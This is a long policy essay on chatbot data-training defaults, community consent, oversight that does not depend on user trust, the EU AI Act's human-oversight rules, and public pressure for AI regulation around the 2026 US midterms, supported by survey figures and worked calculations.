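The case for separate treatment is stronger for children, because they are less able to judge what may happen to their data years later. But to treat teenagers differently, a company has to work out which users are teenagers. OpenAI asks adults it has mistakenly placed in the teen version to verify their age, and may ask for identity documents in some regions, according to CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*. Anthropic may also ask users to confirm their age or identity, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the information this involves. Adults may therefore have to give a chatbot company new, sensitive information to get ordinary settings.

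Guessing someone's age from their chats avoids the need for documents, but it requires analysing the chats, and the guesses can be badly wrong, as they were for the older ChatGPT users in the four-country logs.

A protective default for everyone avoids this problem, at least for training. A 15-year-old would have it without proving her age, and so would a 40-year-old the company mistook for 15. Companies would still need to estimate ages for other purposes, such as limiting sexual or violent content, and to obtain parental consent where the law requires it.

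Involving parents creates a different privacy problem. In ChatGPT, parents can manage a teenager's settings and receive some safety alerts, but they can't read the conversations. Meta shows parents the topics their children raise with its AI, but not the chats themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Even a topic can reveal something private. A girl who asks about contraception may worry more about her father seeing that topic than about the company training on her chats.

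### Paternalism and lost data

Whether a company switches training on or off by default, it decides what happens to the chats of people who never open the settings. Some people object that a protective default is paternalistic, because it assumes that users can't look after themselves. Such a default would restrict people's freedom if it made sharing difficult or impossible, but it restricts them very little if sharing takes one click. Telling people why the setting is off also helps. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of the intent among the features that bear on whether a default is legitimate.

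A more serious objection to opt-in is the loss of useful data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* argues that conversations help make its models more accurate, capable and safe, which benefits even users who share nothing. In the example of 1,000 users, moving from opt-out to opt-in would remove 500 of the 700 contributors, or 71 percent. The remaining 200 would probably be unusual. If most were young and spoke English, the company would learn less about where its chatbot fails older people or speakers of Hausa.

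More than a billion people used Meta AI every month in late 2025, and if a fifth of them opted in, Meta could still train on the chats of 200 million people. The main shortage would be in data on rare cases. A language with 1,000 users might have 200 contributors instead of 700, and a rare disease might drop out of the data altogether. Companies could ask those users directly, explain what is missing and perhaps pay them. That would be slower and more expensive than taking everyone's chats, but companies would reach the people whose data is most useful.

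AI companies already manage without training on some valuable conversations. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' chats, which presumably include many of the difficult professional problems it would most like its models to solve. It is hard to justify protecting a law firm by default but not a man asking about his heart medicine.

Combining two of the options seems best for adults. Training would stay off until the user answered a plain question with two equally prominent buttons, and the chatbot would ask it between tasks. In the example, the 500 silent users would get a real chance to contribute, and anyone who ignored the question would share nothing. The weakness is that companies would be tempted to keep asking until people gave in, so they would have to accept a "no" for a long time, say a year.

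### When a community decides first

All of these settings treat consent as one person's decision. Amugongo and colleagues point out that some research ethics protocols in southern Africa require a community's consent before researchers ask any individual. The people they surveyed often put communal relations above individual freedoms and said the communities they grew up in guided their values.

Information about one member of a community can expose the others, which is one reason to ask the community for consent. In 2010, geneticists published the genomes of indigenous hunter-gatherers from Namibia, who belong to the San peoples. The men had taken part individually, but San leaders objected that the researchers hadn't consulted the community's organisations. In 2017, San representatives in South Africa issued a code of ethics that requires researchers to go through a community approval process.

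People may tell a chatbot things that also concern others who haven't consented. For example, a woman who asks how to care for her brother may reveal that he has HIV. Similarly, if a company trains a model on stories or medical knowledge that belong to a whole village, one person's consent doesn't settle whether the company should use them.

A clinic that wanted to introduce a medical chatbot in such a village could first hold a community meeting to decide whether any conversations may leave the clinic. If the community refused, the company would not train on anyone's chats, even those of patients willing to share them. If it agreed, the clinic would still ask each patient, and sharing would stay off until they said yes.

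The people who speak for a community may not represent all its members. Elders might agree to something that young women would reject, and a patient with a stigmatised illness might not dare to object at a public meeting. Each patient's answer therefore has to stay private, even from whoever led the discussion.

Community consent is much harder to arrange for a general chatbot because it is unclear whom the company should ask. An office worker in Windhoek may belong to a village, a church and a profession that would each give a different answer. Where the African respondents grew up and whether they later moved abroad affected how individualistic they were, so a company couldn't infer a user's wishes from a Namibian phone number. Community consent is better suited to cases where the group is easy to identify, such as recording speakers of a small language or putting a chatbot in a school.

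## How oversight should allow for differences in trust

Companies and regulators learn about many AI errors from users. If a chatbot wrongly tells the man on the blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe, its maker may never find out unless he doubts the answer, looks it up and complains. People who trust AI a lot have less reason to do any of this, so a company that waits for complaints may hear least from the users most exposed to its mistakes. Oversight should therefore rest mainly on checks that don't depend on how much people trust the system.

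### A thousand errors in two countries

Suppose a chatbot answers the same number of questions in India and Canada and gets 1,000 wrong in each. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 63 percent of Indians and 15 percent of Canadians said they trusted AI tools enough not to check their work. Assume that everyone else checks, that people who check notice half the errors, and that they report a tenth of those they notice.

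| | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that users check | 370 | 850 |
| Errors they notice | 185 | 425 |
| Errors they report | about 18 | about 42 |

The chatbot looks more than twice as safe in India, although it is equally bad in both countries. It could make 2,000 errors in India and the company would still receive only 37 reports, fewer than from Canada. A difference of that size is realistic. In February 2026, researchers tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about news the BBC had reported the same day. Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other regional services, so the chatbots made about twice as many errors in Hindi.

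The calculation assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly between people who check and people who don't, but people may skip checking mostly when little is at stake. It also assumes that Indians and Canadians are equally likely to report an error they notice. If Indians reported 23 percent of the errors they noticed instead of 10 percent, the number of reports from each country would be the same.

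The weakest assumption is that the survey answers describe what people do. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* describes a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which 40 percent of Indian users and 24 percent of American users said they checked AI output. At those rates, the same calculation gives 20 reports from India and 12 from the United States, so users in the more trusting country send more. Canadians were also less than half as likely as Indians to say they regularly revised what AI produced. People may not trust a tool enough to skip checking its output, as Ipsos put it, and still seldom check.

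The illustration therefore can't show in which country people report too few problems, but it does show that a company can't compare safety across countries by counting complaints unless it knows how often people in each country check for, notice and report problems.

The rate at which people notice errors is also a guess, and half may be too high. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes research by Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari in which everyone talked with a chatbot but almost nobody challenged it or asked it for evidence. Other obstacles to checking answers are unrelated to trust. In the survey behind *Alignment Debt* (2025), people with poor internet connections checked answers slightly less often than others, probably because checking uses the same connection.

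### Should oversight try to raise trust?

Some policymakers want oversight to make people more willing to use AI. According to the Council of the European Union, one purpose of the EU's AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. People who distrust a good system lose its benefits. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, similarly counts governments' delay in using AI as a risk in itself.

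But trust is a poor target, because a company can raise it without improving its chatbot. Suppose an advertising campaign reassures Canadians, and the share who check falls from 85 to 60 percent. Reports would fall from 42 to 30 with no change in the number of errors, and the company might conclude that its chatbot had become safer.

A better aim is calibrated trust, which would help both the Finn who ignores good advice and the Nigerian who accepts bad advice. To calibrate their trust, users need to know how often the system is wrong at each task in their own language. They can rarely find that out alone, so the company would have to measure it.

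Calibrated trust also protects only people who can decide whether to rely on the system. A job applicant can't protect herself from an employer's hiring software. How much families trusted AI made no difference in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the OECD report describes. The government wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after using an algorithm that disproportionately singled out people with dual nationality or a migrant background.

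The remaining position is that oversight should work regardless of how much people trust AI systems, just as food inspections don't depend on whether diners trust the kitchen. This avoids the problem in the illustration, since an inspector who examines the same number of answers in each country will find the same error rate. It also avoids having to decide whether a group's trust is too high or too low.

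Inspectors will miss rare errors, though. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a dangerous mistake and the chatbot gives ten million answers in Canada. An inspector who reads 2,500 of them has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of the 100 dangerous ones. At the rates in the illustration, users would report about four of the 100. Users can also recognise errors that an inspector can't, such as a chatbot misstating which tablets they take. So inspection should come first, but companies still need users who notice problems and are willing to report them.

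### Audits by language and tests by age

In a random audit, the company randomly samples answers from each language and region, and fluent reviewers with the right expertise mark the errors. If about 10 percent of answers are wrong, 400 answers per language give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, enough to tell a 10 percent error rate from a 20 percent one. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,500 answers per language. That is feasible for Hindi, but harder for a language with few doctors or pharmacists available to review medical answers.

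Auditing real conversations also means that strangers read them. The company could use only chats that people have agreed to share, but those people may ask different questions from everyone else. It could instead write its own test questions. MJRC, a journalism research centre, did this for free chatbots in 15 countries. It compared their answers with short expert accounts of 30 pairs of country and topic, such as the military dictatorship in Argentina. Using test questions protects privacy, but a chatbot may answer an expert's clear question better than a worried patient's vague one.

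Neither kind of audit shows what people do with an answer. To find out, a company has to test the chatbot with users of different ages, including some over 75, who hardly appear in the conversation logs that researchers have studied. Each tester would receive some right answers and some wrong ones, because a test with only right answers would make the most trusting group look best. The company would then record how often each age group accepted each kind of answer.

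Testers should also do some of the tasks without AI help. MIT News reports a four-week study of 67 people who judged whether news headlines and pictures were genuine. They were 21 percent more accurate with an AI system's help, but they became worse at the task when working alone. A company that tested people only with the assistant switched on would have missed this decline. With only 67 participants, the study provides little evidence about whether older or younger people lose more skill.

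### Prompts to check

Chatbots could remind people to verify answers when a mistake would be serious. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to mark how factual a chatbot's answers are, only 38.9 percent of people said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

A general reminder to be careful probably won't achieve much, because people already know they should check a chatbot's answers. In a survey of British and American consumers, the security company F-Secure (2026) found that 89.5 percent considered checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9 percent did it regularly and 35.5 percent rarely or never did. F-Secure sells protection against online risks, so it has an interest in finding careless users, but the gap is very large.

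Rules at work seem no more effective than reminders. Gillespie and colleagues found that 67 percent of employees whose employer had banned generative AI put sensitive or copyrighted material into public AI tools, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. The bans didn't stop the behaviour, but the figures don't prove that bans backfire, since employers may ban AI because their staff were already misusing it.

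A useful prompt would tell people what to check and how. The chatbot could tell the man that this pair of drugs can cause bleeding and that he should ask a pharmacist before taking both, instead of warning him that AI can make mistakes. The prompt should appear only when the stakes justify it, or he will learn to ignore it. The wording needs testing in each language, because the experiment with bilingual speakers found that people can read the same expression of doubt differently in Japanese and English.

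The prompt should depend on the question, not the user's age. Young people report more trust in AI, but the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that in the six countries it covered, they were also more likely to click through to the sources behind an AI-generated answer. Across all ages, about a third of people did so consistently, and 28 percent rarely or never did. Clicking on a source doesn't mean reading it critically, but a company that aimed its warnings at young people could easily be targeting the wrong group.

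### Approval before an agent acts

An AI agent can do more harm than a chatbot that only gives advice, because the agent can order medicine, send a message or spend money. In a survey of 1,287 American adults in December 2025, YouGov found that 68 percent would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action. In a separate survey that month, 18 percent trusted AI systems at least somewhat to make decisions or take actions, and 53 percent didn't. Even in generation Z, the youngest group, 43 percent distrusted such systems and 26 percent trusted them.

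EY (2026) found that nearly one in four people in a group of countries that includes South Korea, India and China had used autonomous AI. EY cautions that its results for India and China represent only people with internet access.

Asking for approval before every step would give most Americans what they say they want, but it might protect them less than asking only about the most consequential steps. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, two of them harmful. If it asks about all 100 and the user reads a fifth of the requests properly, she will catch an average of 0.4 harmful steps. If it asks about only the ten most consequential steps, including both harmful ones, and she reads nine-tenths of those requests properly, she will catch an average of 1.8. The second approach fails if the company leaves the harmful steps out of the ten, so auditors should also sample steps that went ahead without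 a request.

Americans disagree about how closely people should supervise AI at work. In a Connext Global survey reported by HR Dive, 35 percent said AI was reliable with light review, 35 percent said it needed dedicated oversight, and 17 percent said it was reliable without any human oversight.

Asking for approval has the same weakness as relying on error reports, because trusting users may agree without reading. An agent also needs limits that hold even when a user clicks "yes" without thinking, such as a spending cap or an hour's delay before an unusual order goes through. A user who has thought about it could raise the cap. Setting looser limits for a whole country because its people trust AI would weaken the protection where users are least likely to notice a mistake.

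### Complaints that people will make

Many people who notice an AI error have a reason to keep quiet. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 percent of employees had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. An employee in that position can't easily tell her manager that the AI got a figure wrong without revealing that she used it. Workplaces need either a way to report errors anonymously or a promise not to punish people who come forward.

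Consumers may hesitate to report a wrong answer for privacy reasons, since giving a thumbs down in ChatGPT can allow the conversation to be used for training even if they have opted out. A company could fix this by offering an error report that sends only the wrong answer and promising to use it only to correct the fault.

People also need to be able to complain in their own language and without much technical skill. For older users, that could mean a phone number. Companies could also invite reports from pharmacists, teachers and librarians, who see the mistakes AI makes when other people use it. A pharmacist may catch a dangerous answer even when her customer trusts the chatbot completely, so her reports are especially valuable where few users check the answers they get.

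Complaints can rise without the product becoming less safe. If Indians in the illustration began to report a quarter of the errors they noticed instead of a tenth, the company would receive about 46 reports instead of 18 for the same 1,000 errors. A regulator who judged companies by their number of complaints would punish a company for making it easier to complain. Regulators can avoid this by comparing reports with the results of random audits.

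### The safeguards people want

People in countries with very different levels of trust want much the same safeguards. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues asked whether various assurances would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average across the assurances, 83 percent said yes, ranging from 69 percent in Japan to 89 percent in Nigeria and Türkiye.

| Assurance | Would trust the system more, % |
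|---|---|
| A right to keep one's data out of the system | 86 |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84 |
| Human intervention to correct or override the system | 84 |
| Clear accountability if something goes wrong | 82 |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74 |

The 20-point range between countries is much smaller than the 54-point gap in trust between Nigeria and Finland. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share who wanted such assurances rose from 72 percent in 2022 to 80 percent in 2024, with some of the largest increases in Canada, Britain and Finland. These findings offer little support for giving trusting countries weaker safeguards.

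These figures probably overstate how much safeguards would change anyone's trust. It is easy to agree that a safeguard is good, and a habit of agreeing would raise every figure. Independent assurance came last, even though outside auditors are the safeguard that depends least on users. Some people may doubt that the auditors would be independent.

People can support human control without expecting to get it. In its 2025 survey, the OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI.

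| What government agencies would achieve with AI | Confident, % |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to people's needs | 43 |
| Lower costs | 42 |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37 |
| Fair treatment | 35 |
| Openness about how they use AI | 34 |
| Protection of personal information | 32 |

Thirty-six percent were not confident that humans would keep control of critical decisions, almost as many as were confident. On average, 35 percent of people weren't confident about any of the six outcomes. That share was 24 percent among people aged 18 to 29 and 41 percent among those aged 50 and over. General distrust of government can't explain this age gap, because older people trusted their national government slightly more than younger people did. Unfamiliarity with AI may partly explain it.

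A country's general trust in AI is also a poor guide to how its people will see their government's use of it. Norwegians are among the most trusting of AI in the rich world, yet more than 40 percent of them had low confidence in how their government would use it. Among individuals, the strongest predictor of a positive view was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately, though this doesn't show whether the confidence or the positive view came first.

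### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. The company that makes such a system must enable the people who oversee it to stay aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, and to override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

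These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The stand-alone systems include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and the regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

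Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law puts too much of the burden on the companies that make AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A hospital may teach a radiologist about the bias, then give her so many scans that she has no time to question the machine's results. They also argue that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce. F-Secure's survey supports their concern, since most respondents knew that checking was their job and most didn't do it regularly.

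Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects people through the professionals who oversee high-risk AI systems. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so the article will do little for someone who asks one about ibuprofen.

Another part of the Act already covers consumer products. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this seriously distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. (The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern sexual images.)

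An app that used an old man's confusion to sell him a dangerous supplement could break this rule, and so could a talking toy that dared children to do risky stunts. A chatbot that simply makes more mistakes with older people's questions probably wouldn't, because an error isn't exploitation. Living in a country where people trust AI isn't a listed vulnerability. The ban therefore covers deliberate or manipulative designs better than errors that trusting users fail to notice.

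### Public input into model rules

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as when a chatbot should tell someone to see a doctor. They have made a few attempts to involve the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its rules and changed some of those rules.

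A sample of a thousand people is enough to find broad agreement but not to represent many countries separately. If it were split equally among 20 countries, each would have 50 people, and each country's results would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Perhaps five of those 50 people would be 65 or older.

Larger studies can leave out people who don't use AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that Anthropic's interviews with more than 80,000 people in 159 countries found users more worried about AI's mistakes than about being replaced by it. This is useful for deciding what to fix, but everyone interviewed already used Claude, so the interviews left out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them and the many people in India and elsewhere who have barely heard of AI. Employers and government offices may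 still use AI to make decisions that affect these people.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Of the 251 studies Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3 percent covered the United States, 5.6 percent covered India, and only 10.4 percent compared several countries.

Even with a perfect sample, companies would still have to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose 70 percent of Indians and 30 percent of Canadians want a chatbot to answer medical questions without adding a reminder to check. Opinion is evenly split if each country counts equally, but about 69 percent are against the reminder if each person counts equally, because India has far more people. A company could let each user choose the tone or length of answers. A warning about a dangerous combination of drugs is different, because the people most likely to vote against it may be those who would take the drugs without checking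 if they weren't warned.

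## Forecasting public pressure for AI rules

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI, yet in November 2026 hardly any voters gave AI as the reason for their vote. A forecast of public pressure based on distrust alone is therefore likely to be wrong. Forecasters also have to consider how much people care about other issues and whether their country gives them a way to act.

Some people expect public distrust of AI to force stronger rules, because politicians can't defy a worried majority for long. Others expect public opinion to matter little, because voters care more about prices and wars, and companies can wait until the public loses interest. A third group expects the effect to vary by country, depending on whether people can reach those who make the rules.

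### From opinion to policy

Suppose the man on the blood thinner follows a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. For cases like his to produce a rule on medical chatbots through public pressure, five things usually have to happen:

1. Enough other people share his concern.
2. The issue is salient, meaning that it matters to them compared with other issues when they vote, complain or shop.
3. A patients' group, union or party organises them around a specific demand.
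4. They have a channel, such as an election, a referendum, a court or a boycott.
5. The government has the legal power and the staff to write a rule and enforce it.

Polls about trust and worry measure only the first of these steps, and governments can make rules without most of them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few voters were thinking about AI. New rules are therefore not proof that the public demanded them.

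### Trust in governments as regulators

In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54 percent did, according to Stanford HAI, with the United States lowest at 31 percent and Singapore highest at 81 percent. This gap may not mean that Americans want new rules more than Singaporeans do. A separate survey by Ipsos and Google allows a rough check, since it asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to protect industries through regulation.

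| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI, % | Put innovation before regulation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 53 |
| India | 65 | 46 |
| Poland | 61 | 67 |
| Germany | 49 | 63 |
| Great Britain | 39 | 54 |
| Japan | 32 | 67 |
| United States | 31 | 53 |

Americans and Singaporeans are 50 points apart in trust in their governments but gave the same answer about innovation. Across the 19 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two answers is practically zero (−0.06). The innovation question is an imperfect measure of support for rules, since someone who wants medical chatbots tested might still choose scientific progress over protecting industries. But the results give no sign that people who trust their government want fewer rules.

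High trust in AI doesn't imply low demand for rules. Indians are among the world's most trusting of AI, and 54 percent of them put regulation first. People who trust their pharmacy usually still want it inspected, because the inspections are part of why they trust it. Trust may affect how people press for rules more than whether they want them. People who trust their government can support a new rule without campaigning for it, because they expect officials to deal with the problem.

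Distrust of government can weaken pressure too. Someone who thinks officials are incompetent may want rules but see no point in asking for them. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly concerned about AI, and so had the most reason to want rules, generally trusted regulators less than people who were mainly excited. In Greece, 30 percent of the concerned group trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62 percent of the excited group.

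In the United States, answers also depend on who is president. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The national figure rose only from 62 to 67 percent. A forecaster who saw only the national figure would miss these opposite shifts and might mistake a judgement on the president for one on AI policy. Question wording also affects answers. In the same weeks of 2025, Ipsos found that 31 percent of Americans trusted the government on AI, while Pew found 44 percent.

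Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Governments copy each other's laws, so a politician in Kenya or Canada, where majorities trust the EU on AI, might find it easier to propose European-style rules than one in Brazil or Mexico, where about a third or fewer do.

In Germany, 43 percent of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of everyone else, so a change of government could weaken support for European rules even if people's feelings about AI stayed the same. In 19 of the 25 countries, younger adults trusted China to regulate AI more than older adults did. In Spain, 54 percent of younger adults trusted China, compared with 21 percent of older adults. It is unknown whether these younger people will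 keep that view as they age.

### Who wants stricter rules?

Older Americans are much more worried than younger ones that federal AI regulation will not go far enough, according to Stanford HAI's breakdown by age of a 2025 survey. The survey, by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), asked people in all 50 states whether regulation would go too far or not far enough.

| Age | Not far enough, % | Too far, % | Not sure, % |
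|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 38 | 35 | 27 |
| 30–49 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| 50–64 | 42 | 22 | 36 |
| 65 and over | 51 | 16 | 33 |

Under-30s were almost evenly divided between fearing too little regulation and fearing too much, while those aged 65 and over were three times as likely to fear too little as too much. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, older people were also more likely to say that AI needs regulation. Yet by early 2026 young Americans were the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society. Evidently, people can expect harm without wanting federal rules to prevent it. Young people use AI more, so they may have more to lose from clumsy rules. They may also have come to favor regulation more since the survey.

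The CHIP50 question is hard to interpret because it is about what people think the government *will* do. Someone who wants mild rules but expects none would answer "not far enough", and so would someone who wants a ban.

Forty-five percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans feared too little regulation, a smaller gap than the one between age groups. Bipartisan support makes a law easier to pass, but gives voters less reason to choose a party based on the issue.

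### AI in the November 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm congressional elections were the first big test of whether voters would act on their concern about AI. Polls seem to disagree about how much it mattered. In a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But exit polls found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

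Both results can be right, because a voter can call many issues major factors but name only one as the main reason. A voter who names the cost of living may be thinking partly of her electricity bill and a nearby data centre. A young worker who names the economy may fear losing his job to AI. The 1 percent figure therefore understates AI's influence, and the exit poll may overstate it, since people can easily call an issue major when a pollster brings it up.

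If AI is really the deciding issue for only 1 percent of voters, it can change few election results. Even if all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 2 points, and most races aren't that close.

Local votes were far more one-sided, with voters taking the side opposed to data centres in 40 of 41 contests. They approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The places that voted weren't typical of the country, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where a dispute already exists. But a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed one too, but most of them still voted Republican.

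A local ballot measure removes most of the obstacles to turning public opinion into policy. Voters decide a single question, so it doesn't have to compete with issues such as the war in Iran. Neighbours can organise in person, and a town that controls land use can refuse permission for a data centre. None of this applies to a rule on how companies test their models. The ballot results are good evidence that people dislike having data centres nearby, but weaker evidence of what they want from AI law. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told a Newsweek event that people in focus groups described the buildings as soulless and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. For at least some of them, dislike of the buildings reflected a broader unease about technology companies.

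It is harder to tell how AI as an issue affected candidates. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. But Newsweek doesn't compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, so the count can't show whether boosters were more likely to lose. If four in five Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, we would expect 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

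A simpler explanation for most of the losses is that it was a bad year for Republicans. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) reports a poll of about 79,500 voters in which 44 percent said they had used their House vote to oppose Trump, and roughly a third called the Iran war crucial to their choice. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had grown more sceptical of data centres before the election but still lost.

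However, legislators also respond to issues that don't decide votes. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who already wants stricter AI rules can push for them with little fear that voters will punish them. Rules are still possible while AI is a low priority for voters, but the decision rests with politicians and whoever lobbies them.

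### Money and organisation

AI companies and their investors organised well before most voters did. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours rapid development and light regulation, and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, received $20 million from Anthropic (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes both groups). The dispute is therefore partly between companies, and some of the money supports regulation.

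Fortune (2026) reports that in a Democratic primary in New York, groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Neither side had spent heavily to elect him, and he promised not to take instructions from either.

Leading the Future's overall record looks better, though a fund that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its money changes nothing. Of the 28 candidates it had backed, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories in the general election. Spending can also backfire by drawing attention to the subject. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie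 Andrews won after running advertisements about "Data Center Darline" against a senator who had received $4.5 million in AI money.

Distrust of the people who run AI companies makes them an obvious target for campaigners. Surveys on both sides of the Atlantic find that distrust of AI extends to the executives promoting it, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). Pew's February 2026 survey found that 59 percent of Americans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The backlash against AI grew considerably over those two years, which suggests that distrust of companies does not produce political pressure by itself.

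Young Americans are suspicious of both AI and the politicians who might regulate it. In the poll of 18-to-34-year-olds that Talev describes, 36 percent trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, a larger share than trusted either one. Ninety-six percent were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, so a campaign about AI has to compete with everyday bills for their attention. And despite their fear for jobs, 71 percent were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. A campaign that connects AI to wages or rent is more likely to benefit from young people's anger than one about the technology alone.

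### A forecast that would have failed

In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have argued that American concern about AI would slowly fade. Fifty-nine percent of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 39 percent of under-30s. If people kept their views for life, overall concern would fall as younger generations replaced older ones.

Over two years, new adults replace roughly 3 in every 100 members of the adult population. If 59 percent of the group leaving are concerned and 39 percent of the group entering are, the national figure would fall by 3 × 0.20, or 0.6 percentage points. The forecast for 2026 would have been about 50.4 percent, down from 51. Over 20 years, the fall would have been about 6 points.

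In 2026 the figure was 52 percent, according to McClain and Park. The forecast would have missed this national total by less than 2 points, about the survey's margin of error, but it would have been badly wrong for age groups. Anyone checking only the total might have thought the method was sound.

| Age | Forecast for 2026, % | Actual, % |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39 | 55 |
| 50–64 | 55 | 47 |
| All adults | 50 | 52 |

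(The forecast for people aged 50 to 64 is 1 point below their 2024 figure because some less worried people in their late forties move into the group.) The errors for these two groups partly cancelled out in the national total.

Even when the method's assumptions hold, generational replacement would have moved the national figure by only about 0.3 points a year, whereas concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 alone. The gap between old and young is now only 4 points, so repeating the calculation from 2026 gives a fall of about 1 point in 20 years. A forecaster should instead expect long flat stretches with occasional jumps, and be modest about predicting when the jumps will come.

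### Voters are older than the population

Politicians have more reason to listen to people who vote, and those people are older than the population as a whole. People over 50 cast 56 percent of votes in 2024 and 64 percent in the 2022 midterms, according to a Pew analysis reported by KSL, a Utah news outlet. Under-30s cast 10 percent of votes in the 2026 midterms, as CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* reports. (CIRCLE is a research centre on young voters at Tufts University.)

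These figures can be used to estimate how concerned the electorate is. Exact vote shares for Pew's four age groups aren't available for 2026, so the table is based on the assumption that over-50s again cast 64 percent of votes, split evenly between the two older groups. The 2024 estimate is based on the same even split, with 15 percent of votes from under-30s.

| Age | Share of 2024 voters, % | Concerned in 2024, % | Share of 2026 voters, % | Concerned in 2026, % |
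|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 15 | 39 | 10 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 29 | 47 | 26 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 28 | 56 | 32 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 28 | 59 | 32 | 59 |
| Electorate, estimated | | 52 | | 53 |
| All adults | | 51 | | 52 |

The electorate was only about 1 point more concerned than the adult population in both years. Changing the split between the two older groups by 4 points in either direction leaves the 2026 estimate between 52 and 53 percent. The calculation also assumes that voters are as concerned as non-voters of the same age, which may be wrong, particularly among young people.

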